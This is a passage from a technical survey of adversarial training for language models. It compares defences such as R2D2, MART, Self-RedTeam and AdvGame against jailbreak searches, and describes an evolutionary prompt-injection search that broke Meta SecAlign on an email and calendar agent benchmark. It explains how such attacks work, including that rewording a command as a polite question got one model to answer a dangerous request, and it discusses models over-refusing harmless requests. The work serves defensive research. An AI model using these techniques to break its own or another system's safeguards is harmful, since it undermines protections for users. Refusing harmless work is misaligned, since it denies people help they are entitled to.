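Zephyr is an imperfect baseline because its developers also trained it on people's preferences between answers, a stage that R2D2's training left out. But this can't explain why the gap between the two models is 64 points for GCG and under 6 for TAP. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that R2D2 helps less against attacks unlike GCG, and suggest that training may need several kinds of attack. Llama 2, whose developers used several rounds of attacks written by people, was much weaker than R2D2 against GCG and much stronger against PAIR and TAP.

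R2D2 did far better against AutoDAN, the one evolutionary attack in the table, but this may have more to do with AutoDAN's scoring than with evolution. AutoDAN's scores depend on the probability of a harmful answer, the same kind of quantity that GCG raises and the away loss pushes down. Training against GCG could therefore have removed the signal AutoDAN uses to select prompts. PAIR, TAP and Rainbow Teaming instead rely on a judge that reads the reply. If this explanation is right, R2D2's 17% against AutoDAN is weak evidence of how it would fare against a modern evolutionary attack, and the rates for PAIR and TAP are a better guide.

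The last row of the table shows that R2D2 complied with 14.2% of plain requests. It complied with only 5.5% of requests with a suffix optimised against it, so adding the suffix made the attack less effective. The difference is largest for the 100 behaviours that come with a background document. R2D2 complied with 48% of these requests when they were plain, 21% with a GCG suffix, and none with a suffix made for another model. Zephyr complied with 86% of the same requests when they were plain and 82.3% with a suffix made for another model, so gibberish alone doesn't usually make a model refuse. R2D2 seems to have learned to refuse requests with strange suffixes. This would explain its excellent scores against GCG, but it wouldn't help against a fluent prompt.

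### Perturbing embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, dropped the search over tokens and perturbed the embeddings directly. Their attack adds a small perturbation $\delta$ to the embeddings of the harmful request and improves it step by step:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\delta_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log p_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta_k)\big)$$

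Here $\hat{y}$ is a harmful answer and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient shows how to change each number to make the harmful answer more likely, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each change. The attack takes ten such steps and keeps each token's perturbation within a radius $\epsilon$ of 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size. The perturbed embeddings generally match no real words, so they are useful for training but not to an attacker who can only type text.

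One perturbation takes 20 passes through the model, while R2D2's five GCG steps take 2,570, about 128 times as many. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that their entire training run took 299 times less computation than R2D2's. That figure assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500. With 500 steps and everything else unchanged, the factor would be about 75.

They tested two training methods. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses toward and away losses like R2D2's, along with ordinary conversations to preserve usefulness. Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) does without those conversations. It compares the model in training, $\theta$, with the original model, $\theta_0$:

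$$h=\log\frac{p_{\theta}(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

$$L_{\text{CAPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

In these formulas, $y$ is the safe answer. The quantity $h$ measures how far the model's preference has moved from the harmful answer to the safe one, compared with the original model's preference on the same request without an attack. The loss is smallest when $h$ equals $1/(2\beta)$ and rises again beyond that, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

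The researchers trained five models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters and attacked them with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, using 40 behaviours from HarmBench. PAIR succeeded on 10% of these against a CAT model and 40% against R2D2. After CAPO training, Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, resisted all three attacks on every behaviour. But PAIR still had a high success rate against Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B models trained with CAT.

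These results are promising, but the test was small. The 10% and 40% amount to 4 and 16 behaviours, and no successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. The researchers checked that the perturbations were responsible by training Gemma, a Google model, with CAPO but without the attack, and it became no more robust.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the embedding attack could replace GCG in training. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was calculated from about four data points. Both attacks are also gradient attacks, so the correlation doesn't show that loss under either one predicts resistance to PAIR.

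Robustness to small perturbations may not extend to rewritten prompts. The perturbation moves each token of the request only slightly in embedding space, while PAIR can replace the entire text with something much longer. Theoretical work has so far concentrated on suffixes. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* analyses simplified transformers trained on linear regression. It proves a bound on the damage from adversarial suffixes, and the bound shrinks as the radius of the embedding perturbations used in training grows. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on suffixes of one length protected models against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length. Neither result covers a request that an attacker has entirely reworded.

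### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the model. Suppose $h_l(x)$ is the model's internal state after layer $l$. The objective is then

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\log p_{\theta}\big(\hat{y}\mid h_l(x)+\delta\big)$$

The attacker takes gradient steps on $\delta$ to make the bad answer $\hat{y}$ more likely, and pulls $\delta$ back whenever it exceeds the radius $\epsilon$. Training then changes the parameters to make that answer less likely. Perturbing the embeddings is the special case in which $\delta$ is applied before the first layer. Circuit breakers also train on internal states, but without searching for a worst-case perturbation. If developers can't predict the bad answer, they can use an untargeted perturbation, which pushes the model away from the right answer.

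Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, adapted the method to harmless requests that people might word in different ways. They compared ten paraphrases of each of 100 requests and found that the paraphrase with the worst answer tended to lie further from the original in the model's internal state than paraphrases usually lie from one another. The correlation between this distance and the loss in quality was modest, at 0.36. They therefore replaced the fixed radius with a search for the largest perturbation that barely changes the model's loss on the right answer. The perturbation $\delta$ follows

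$$\delta_{k+1}=\delta_k-\eta\,\nabla_{\delta}\Big(-\|\delta_k\|+\lambda\big(|J_{\delta}-J_0|-\epsilon\big)\Big)$$

where $J_0$ and $J_{\delta}$ are the losses without and with the perturbation, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\epsilon$ now limits the change in loss. The weight $\lambda$ rises when the perturbation breaks that limit. After training, the models' win rate on the worst paraphrase, judged against GPT-4's answers, was 0.5 to 4 percentage points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

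The test did not include jailbreaks, and its paraphrases kept the meaning of the request, which an attacker needn't do. Still, prompt-level searches rely on rewording, and the small gain suggests that internal perturbations are a rough substitute for rewording.

### The cost to ordinary usefulness

R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, another chat model built on the same base. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that R2D2 had preserved general performance.

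Xhonneux and colleagues found a problem that this score did not reflect. Most requests in HarmBench are commands, so they wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The same change of wording made it answer a dangerous request that it otherwise refused. It had learned to refuse commands as well as strange suffixes. An evolutionary search would easily find this workaround, since turning a command into a polite question is about the simplest mutation a language model could propose.

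Standard benchmarks can easily miss such failures. Researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a conversation with a user, so a model can refuse most requests in conversation and still score well. CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer of the harmless commands than R2D2, though Xhonneux and colleagues noticed some of the same sensitivity to phrasing in their own models.

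They also trained seven versions of Gemma with different values of $\epsilon$ and $\beta$. A larger $\epsilon$ or a smaller $\beta$ made the model more robust but less capable. The version at one extreme was highly robust but useless, while the version at the other was slightly more capable than the original model and easier to attack. A low ASR is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests under the same conditions.

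### Transfer across attacks on text scorers

All the jailbreak results above depend on a judge to decide whether a reply is harmful. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoided this dependence by attacking models that output a score. The models included reward models, which rate answers for use in training other models, and retrievers and rerankers, which search engines use to score how relevant a passage is to a query. In most of their attacks on reward models, the attacker edits a bad answer until it outscores a good one, so comparing the two scores shows whether the attack succeeded.

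At each step, the search makes 16 new versions of each of its 16 edited texts, then selects the best 16 from among the new versions and up to eight of the old ones. It runs for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 candidates. This is effectively an evolutionary attack with mutation and selection but no recombination. The edits come from one of three sources: random changes to characters and words; HotFlip, a gradient method for choosing token swaps that works much like GCG; or a language model that proposes words to fit the context.

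The table gives results for a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B, using attacks on 300 bad answers. The figures in brackets are the average number of edits, counting failed attacks as 512. The last column covers a different attack, in which the researchers insert an unrelated sentence into a good answer and count any rise in its score as a success.

| Training | Random edits | HotFlip swaps | Natural word swaps | Inserted sentence |
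|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Embedding perturbations | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Combined, including random edits | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

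HotFlip training lowered the success rate of HotFlip attacks by 27 percentage points and of random edits by 20. Natural word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, but they needed 76 edits on average instead of 49. That is a modest improvement by the standard Jain and colleagues proposed, because the attacker has to do more work, but almost no improvement by Nasr and colleagues' standard. Tamber and colleagues used a large budget because smaller ones had made their models look more robust than they were.

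Embedding perturbations helped less than HotFlip swaps in Tamber and colleagues' experiment, but CAT did better than R2D2 in the comparison on jailbreaks. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. For example, Tamber and colleagues used one gradient step per perturbation, while CAT used ten.

Resistance carried over even less between kinds of attack in rerankers, where each kind of training worked well against its own attack but did not help against the other. Inserting an unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score 21.1% of the time without adversarial training, 21.8% after HotFlip training and 20.1% after training on embedding perturbations. Training on inserted sentences cut the rate to 0.2%, but HotFlip attacks then succeeded every time, up from 97.9%, and needed fewer edits.

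Combining the methods gave the broadest protection, as Mazeika and colleagues had suggested it might, and hardly affected ordinary performance. The reward model's average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%, and the reranker's score on search benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 62.4. Performance may suffer more in text generators. *MixAT* (2025) combines rephrased prompts with embedding perturbations to train chat models, and Tamber and colleagues say its gains in robustness often come with a loss of effectiveness.

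They also tested their reward models against an attacker that writes ordinary prose: a language model trained to maximise the reward model's score. Such a model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way with an ordinary reward model and with versions that had received the combined training. An AI judge preferred the answers of the models trained with the robust versions about 46% of the time and those of the model trained with the ordinary version 39% to 43% of the time, with the rest ties. The advantage is small but statistically significant, and suggests that some of the robustness carries over to natural language. It is unclear how much of this comes from the gradient attacks, because the combined training also included inserted sentences and random edits.

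## Training attackers and defenders in alternating rounds

After one round of training on evolved prompts, Llama 2 resisted nearly all of the old attacks, but 39% of the prompts from a new search worked. The natural next step is to train the model on the new attacks as well, search again, and repeat. R2D2 was also trained on new attacks throughout, but those were strange suffixes, while the attacks in these rounds are in ordinary language, like those from a modern evolutionary search.

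Repeated rounds of training help. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a defender together, which cut PAIR's success rate against a small Qwen model from 45% of harmful goals to 7%. It is less clear how much of this reduction came from updating the attacker, or how well the model would resist a new attacker trained specifically to break it.

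### The training loop

The defender is the model that developers want to protect, and the attacker is usually another language model. Most systems follow roughly this procedure:

1. The attacker rewrites a set of seed requests into prompts meant to fool the current defender.
2. The defender answers them, and a judge scores the answers.
3. The program collects the prompts that drew harmful answers, along with examples of safe answers.
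4. It trains the defender to give the safe answers.
5. It trains the attacker to write more prompts like the successful ones.
6. It returns to the first step with both updated models.

Early systems trained the attacker and defender in a few long rounds, while recent ones use reinforcement learning and may update both models after every batch of prompts. They also include harmless seed requests, which the attacker rewrites to look dangerous. The defender loses if it refuses these requests, so it can't win by refusing everything.

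This kind of attacker, like a modern evolutionary search, writes fluent text and learns from a judge's verdict on the target model's reply. Resistance to it therefore seems more likely to carry over to evolutionary search than resistance to GCG did.

### Three tests of the finished defender

Papers often report a low success rate without making clear how hard the test was. A developer can attack the finished defender in three ways:

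- With the attacker from training. This is the easiest test to pass, because the defender has spent its whole training learning to beat this opponent. A low success rate may only mean that the attacker got stuck.
- With a fresh copy of the attacker, trained from scratch against the finished defender. It uses the same method but has none of the old attacker's habits, so it may find weaknesses that the old one had stopped looking for.
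- With a different search method, such as PAIR or an evolutionary attack. This tests whether the resistance extends beyond the method used in training, although an off-the-shelf search may be too weak to find what is left.

The second search against Llama 2 was close to the fresh-copy test, since it used the same method and started again on the trained model. None of the systems below has a fresh-copy result among its main findings, which is a serious gap because there is no result to compare directly with the 39%.

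### One round of hardening

Two early experiments stopped after one round but help show what further rounds would have to fix. In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) tested attacks on simple addition, so they did not have to judge whether a reply was harmful. They had one model write a misleading argument for a wrong answer, inserted the argument into an addition problem for a second model, and counted the attack as successful if the second model gave the wrong answer. They kept the successful arguments. They then trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a reply that contained the right answer and 0 otherwise.

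Training on 30,000 attacks from the same attacker instead of 500 barely changed the model's accuracy on held-out attacks, which is a reason to change the attacker between rounds. The researchers also tested five attacks they had written by hand, which had worked almost every time on the original model. Training weakened four of them, but the fifth, a pseudo-philosophical argument about the meaning of numbers, still worked. For some attacks, a small change to the end of the prompt was enough to undo the protection.

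Training for more than about 1,000 steps also made the model much worse at copying short strings and equations, even though its resistance to attacks was still slowly improving. A developer who runs many rounds has to keep checking for this kind of damage.

In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 2 model to add fluent suffixes to harmful requests. They used it to generate 2,000 attacks against Vicuna 7B and another 2,000 against Mistral 7B, then trained each model to refuse the attacks generated against it. With one attempt per goal, the attacker's success rate on held-out goals fell from 43.3% to 0.9% for Vicuna and from 58.7% to zero for Mistral. With six attempts, it fell from 81.8% to 3.8% for Vicuna and from 93.3% to 1.9% for Mistral. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.3 points, but this is again little evidence about whether the models refuse harmless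 requests.

The same attacker then continued learning against the trained models and became about a third as effective as it had been against the originals. If that ratio applies to the one-attempt rates above, its success rate recovered to about 14% against Vicuna and 20% against Mistral. Llama 2 showed the same pattern.

Even these figures may overstate how well the trained models resist attacks. The default judge checked for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which the models had just learned to produce. In one example from the paper, a model apologized and then gave the harmful information, and the judge counted the attack as failed.

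### Four rounds of MART

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker and a defender in alternation for four rounds. Both started from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with little safety training. The researchers wrote about 2,400 attack prompts by hand and used 1,700 for training and the rest for testing.

In each round, the attacker receives prompts that worked before and writes similar ones. Two reward models then score the defender's answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The defender trains only on its own answers that score well on both, which discourages curt refusals. The attacker trains on earlier successful prompts paired with the new successful prompts it wrote in response, so it effectively learns which ways of mutating a prompt work.

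The table shows the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, according to the safety reward model.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out handwritten attacks | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's collection of attacks | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the current attacker | n/a | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

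The last row shows that the attacker also improved. In round 2 it succeeded slightly more often than before, even though the defender had improved on both fixed sets. By round 4 the attacker's prompts still worked about twice as often as the handwritten ones. That gap is far smaller than the one between 0.3% and 39% for Llama 2, but the attacks were also weaker. MART's attacker writes each prompt once, whereas a Rainbow Teaming archive contains the best of hundreds of attempts per cell.

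Ge and colleagues stopped after round 4 because so few attacks succeeded that it was hard to collect enough data for another round. This may mean the attacker had stopped finding new kinds of attack while the defender still had weaknesses. They suggest bringing in other attack methods or human testers at that point.

The safety reward model's scores also overstated the progress, probably because the same model had selected the training data. By its scores, unsafe answers to the handwritten attacks fell by 85% after four rounds. Human annotators found that they fell by about half, from 17.2% to 8.0%, and rated 4.2% of Llama 2-chat 70B's answers unsafe.

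Helpfulness scores on ordinary questions fell by 3% to 4% between rounds 1 and 4 on the researchers' own test set and hardly changed on AlpacaEval, a public test of how well models follow instructions. Neither test covers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Updating the attacker mattered. When Ge and colleagues showed the attacker examples of attacks but never changed its weights, it produced the fewest successful attacks and safety improved the least. GCG suffixes were the most effective attacks in the first round, but they stopped working once the defender had trained on them, and that training did little to help it resist attacks written in ordinary language. *MTSA* (2025), a later multi-round method for multi-turn conversations, uses MART as a baseline.

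### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a single model as both attacker and defender. In their system, Self-RedTeam, the model rewrites a seed request as an attack and then answers that attack. In each role, it reasons privately before writing. The defender receives one reward for a harmless answer and another for refusing only when the request is harmful, and the attacker receives the opposite rewards.

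The paper offers a theoretical guarantee for games of this kind:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the attacker's strategy, $\pi_D$ is the defender's, and $r(x,y)$ scores the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. An unsafe answer scores below zero, and a plain refusal scores zero. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

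At an equilibrium, every answer the defender gives is safe. The defender can always refuse everything and score zero, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt drew an answer with a negative score, the attacker could gain by sending that prompt every time, which would push the average below zero. But at an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

Like Mądry and colleagues' min-max formula, the guarantee depends on an attacker that always finds the worst prompt, but training only approximates such an attacker. The guarantee also defines "safe" by the reward model's score.

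Self-play helped, but much less than the theorem might suggest. The researchers attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 with PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns. PAIR's success rate fell from 22–31% to 11–19%, and X-Teaming's fell from 76–88% to 62–80%. X-Teaming's results are all multiples of two percentage points, so it was probably tested on about 50 goals, and the smaller drops could be noise. The training used single prompts, and it seems to have given little protection against attacks that take several turns.

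AutoDAN is the only evolutionary attack in these tests, and its results varied greatly with model size. Its success rate fell from 51.8% to 45.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 55.5% to 33.6% for the 7-billion model, and from 17.0% to 10.5% for the 14-billion model.

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks, using the 14B model. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, the attack success rate (ASR) was 74.2% for the original model, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. On DAN, another collection, the two methods were about equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%. This is reasonable evidence for regenerating attacks during training, but both test sets were fixed. Testing resistance to evolving prompts would require running a new search for attacks against both trained models.

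The 14B model's compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, rose slightly from 95.6% to 96.3%. But self-play alone sharply reduced the quality of its ordinary conversation, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. The researchers had to mix ordinary examples into the training to bring the win rate back up to 38.1%. This gave up part of the safety gain, as the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 37.2% with those examples and 27.2% without them.

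### Separate models in a non-zero-sum game

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues think it is a mistake to have one model play both attacker and defender, since a model that can write harmful attacks on request is already unsafe. Their system, AdvGame, keeps the two separate. They also object to rewarding the attacker for everything that is bad for the defender, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which would teach the defender little about safety. In AdvGame, the attacker wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

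For each seed request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender answers each one twice. A judge compares the answers in pairs, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than scoring each answer. Training then makes the preferred prompts and answers more likely, for up to 1,000 steps.

The table gives the share of HarmBench goals on which each attack succeeded. PAIR, TAP and GCG used default settings to search for attacks against each finished model. AdvGame's own attacker wrote ten prompts per goal, and the attack counted as a success if at least one of them worked.

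| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

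GCG succeeded against AdvGame's models about a quarter of the time, and TAP about a tenth of the time. R2D2 showed nearly the opposite pattern, resisting GCG well and TAP badly. The models differ in other ways, but each method did best against attacks similar to those used in its training. Paulus and colleagues deliberately left unreadable attacks out of AdvGame's training because a filter can catch them.

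HarmBench's fixed jailbreaks had an ASR of 4.7% against the AdvGame version of Qwen and 7.4% against the AdvGame version of Llama. New searches with PAIR and TAP succeeded at most about twice as often. Training in the loop therefore seems to have closed much of the gap that one round left open in Llama 2, at least for attacks in fluent language. An evolutionary search that uses a language model to mutate prompts also produces fluent text, so it might do equally badly, but nobody has reported that test. PAIR and TAP at default settings are also much less persistent than the attacks Nasr and colleagues ran.

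Small differences between published success rates don't mean much, because results for the same method can differ widely between research groups. Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam cut PAIR's success rate against the 7B Qwen model by 39%, from 30.5% to 18.5%. Paulus and colleagues tested a version from Self-RedTeam's developers and measured a cut of 17%, from 45.0% to 37.2%.

AdvGame also made both models less likely to comply with harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. The Llama model's compliance fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, and Qwen's fell from 100% to 94.4%. Llama's compliance on XSTest rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so testing with XSTest alone would have missed the drop. MMLU scores, which measure general ability, were almost unchanged for both models.

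### How much the adaptive attacker contributes

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time and tested the resulting Qwen models on fixed sets of attacks. The figures are the share of attack prompts that succeeded.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker never improves | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
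| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Latest models generate the training data | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

In the third row, the attacker still writes new prompts throughout training and learns the required format, but it doesn't learn to attack better. The defender did almost as well on HarmBench as with the full method, and roughly half as well on WildJailbreak. Changing the judge or the source of the training data worsened the defender's results much more. AdvGame's advantage on these tests seems to come mostly from a good judge and stable training, and less from the attacker's improvement.

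These results may understate the benefit of adapting the attacker. Training against a better attacker should help most against attacks that search for weaknesses, and fixed collections of prompts can't measure that benefit. Running PAIR or an evolutionary attack against the model from the third row would settle the question with fairly little compute.

### Attacker collapse

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can end up relying on a single trick, much as an ordinary evolutionary population fills up with versions of one good prompt. The attacker's success rate still looks excellent, but it may have no other trick to use once the defender learns to resist that one.

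Liu and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. By the end, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, according to GPT-4o, which sorted them into 35 tactics. The attacker kept writing prompts about disinformation campaigns, even when the seed request was about something else. Only about 60% of its rewrites preserved the intent of the original request.

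Self-play largely prevented the collapse. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks, because a tactic stopped earning rewards once the defender had learned to block it. This works only if the defender learns fast enough to make the old tactic unrewarding and the attacker still tries others often enough to find a new one.

Other systems keep attacks varied more directly. AdvPrompter stores up to 256 promising suffixes in a replay buffer and trains the attacker on samples from the buffer as well as on the newest suffixes. R2D2's regular resets served the same purpose, and an archive like Rainbow Teaming's should also help.

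### Cycling

The defender can have the opposite problem and forget how to resist earlier attacks. In the harmless example from the first section, suppose the attacker can use either paint catalogues or poems to make the target write "blue". Each works 80% of the time against a defender that hasn't recently trained on it, and 5% of the time against one that has. The attacker starts with catalogues, and the defender learns to resist them. When the attacker switches to poems, the defender trains on poems and forgets how to resist catalogues, so the attacker goes back to catalogues.

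The attacker can keep switching between two tricks forever. At the end of every round, the developer tests the defender on the latest attacks, which use one trick, and measures an attack success rate of 5%, while the other trick would work 80% of the time.

A table showing how well each round's attacks work against each round's defender would reveal cycling. Let $s_{ij}$ be the success rate of the attacks from round $i$ against the defender from round $j$. After training on round $i$'s attacks, $s_{ij}$ should fall and stay low as $j$ increases. If it rises again, an old weakness has returned. The main results for the systems above don't include such a table, so it is hard to say how common cycling is in language models.

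The indirect evidence for cycling is mixed. MART trained its defender only on the current round's prompts, which should make forgetting more likely, yet unsafe answers on both fixed test sets became rarer in every round. Four rounds may be too few for forgetting to appear. AdvGame generates its training prompts and answers using a moving average of each model's recent weights. When it used the latest weights instead, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the models had overfitted to recent changes, which would be consistent with cycling but doesn't demonstrate it.

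The simplest remedy is to keep old attacks and mix them into the defender's training. This protects against those attacks, but not necessarily against attacks found by a new search. Saving the earlier attackers themselves, as CoER does for prompt injection, is better in principle because they can write new prompts in their old style.

Developers can also train against several attackers at once. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work on prompt injection that did this. A defender that faces every attacker in each round is less likely to lose its resistance to one while learning to resist another. But each additional attacker needs its own training and queries to the defender, and copies of one model trained with the same reward may well find the same attack.

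## Meta SecAlign, StruQ and circuit breakers under adaptive search

The AdvGame and Self-RedTeam evaluations used off-the-shelf attacks such as PAIR, mostly at default settings. Nasr and colleagues ran a more persistent evolutionary search against Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection. The search succeeded on 96% of tasks, compared with 5% for a fixed attack template. Their reinforcement-learning attacker also broke two other trained defences, StruQ and circuit breakers, in every case they tested.

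These results are strong evidence against training on simple, prewritten attacks. They are weaker evidence about adversarial training in general, because none of the three models had trained on attacks from a search like this one. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) have since trained a model on attacks found by a search, and the same evolutionary attack succeeded against that model on 8.8% of tasks.

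### What the three defences train on

Prompt injection works because a model confuses the data it is reading with the instructions it should follow. *StruQ* (2024) uses a front end to put the user's request and outside data in separate, marked fields. It then fine-tunes the model on examples with stray instructions in the data field, so that the model learns to follow only the request. The paper claims security against a wide range of human-written injections, but only an improvement against injections found by optimisation.

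Meta SecAlign keeps the separate fields and changes the training. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) builds each training example from two unrelated ones. In one case, the user asks for a recipe and the data field names the dish, an omelette. The second example supplies a question about the origins of yoga, which is added to the data. The preferred answer is the recipe the original model gives without the yoga question, and the rejected answer is its response to the yoga question alone. The added instruction comes before the data in 45% of examples and after it in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, a fake reply precedes the added instruction, as if the model had already finished the user's task.

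The model trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $x'$ be the recipe request with the yoga question in its data, $y$ the recipe, and $\hat{y}$ the answer about yoga. The strength of a model's preference for the recipe is

$$\Delta_{\theta}(x')=\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x')-\log p_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x')$$

and DPO minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_{\theta}(x')-\Delta_{\theta_0}(x')\big]\Big)$$

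where $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls as the trained model's preference for the recipe rises above the original model's.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) presents circuit breakers as a defence against jailbreaks and an alternative to adversarial training. The method changes the internal states that accompany harmful text so that they no longer resemble the original model's. Another part of the training preserves the states behind refusals. Removing that part made the model more robust but less capable.

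Nasr and colleagues group Meta SecAlign, StruQ and circuit breakers as defences trained against existing attacks, and describe the defences' training examples as a mixture of hand-made rules and optimisation. This account fits only loosely, because Meta SecAlign uses template injections without searching for the wording most likely to fool the model, and circuit breakers target harmful output regardless of the prompt that produced it.

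### The evolutionary search

Nasr and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant with access to applications such as email, calendars and Slack. The assistant acts through tool calls, such as a command to send a message. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, and the attack succeeds if the assistant carries out the attacker's task. They used 80 pairs from three of the benchmark's four suites, leaving out the banking suite because they considered it less realistic.

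They built the attack on OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving computer programs with a language model. For each of the 80 pairs, the search runs as follows:

1. The controller, the program that manages the search, selects some earlier injections, including both random ones and the best found so far.
2. The mutator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads these injections along with their scores and the assistant's reactions, and writes eight new ones.
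3. The program plants each new injection in the data and runs the assistant on the user's task.
4. A critic, another language model, scores the result from 1 to 10.
5. The controller stores the injections with their scores and feedback, and the cycle repeats for up to 800 queries.

One query is a full run of the assistant, which may take several tool calls.

The controller divides its candidates into islands, populations that evolve separately, so an early success on one island can't immediately take over the rest. It also keeps a MAP-Elites archive, sorted by the length and diversity of the injections. Chen, Peng and colleagues give the details in a published reimplementation, which one of the original researchers confirmed. The controller uses five islands of up to 100 candidates each, and every ten generations each island passes its best candidate to the next. The archive is a ten-by-ten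 grid, with length divided into steps of 64 characters and diversity measured as the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

Rainbow Teaming sorted prompts by topic and style to build a varied collection. Here the attacker already has a fixed goal and needs only one working injection, so the grid serves only to keep the search from settling too early on one form of text.

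Nasr and colleagues doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much. They tried a simpler version with a single population, found that multiple populations (islands) worked better in a few settings, and used islands everywhere else without tuning. The critic's scores matter more because they let the search build on prompts that almost succeed.

### Meta SecAlign under the search

Meta SecAlign 70B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two gives a fairly clean measure of the training's effect. Nasr and colleagues tested both models alone and with seven added defences. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching change how the assistant presents text to the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard are filters that look for injections, and MELON compares two runs of the assistant. In the table, static ASR is the share of tasks on which AgentDojo's fixed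 attack template succeeds. Search ASR is the share on which the search finds a working injection within 800 queries. The median refers to the number of queries up to the first success.

| Added defence | Llama 3.3: static ASR | Llama 3.3: search ASR | Llama 3.3: median | Meta SecAlign: static ASR | Meta SecAlign: search ASR | Meta SecAlign: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
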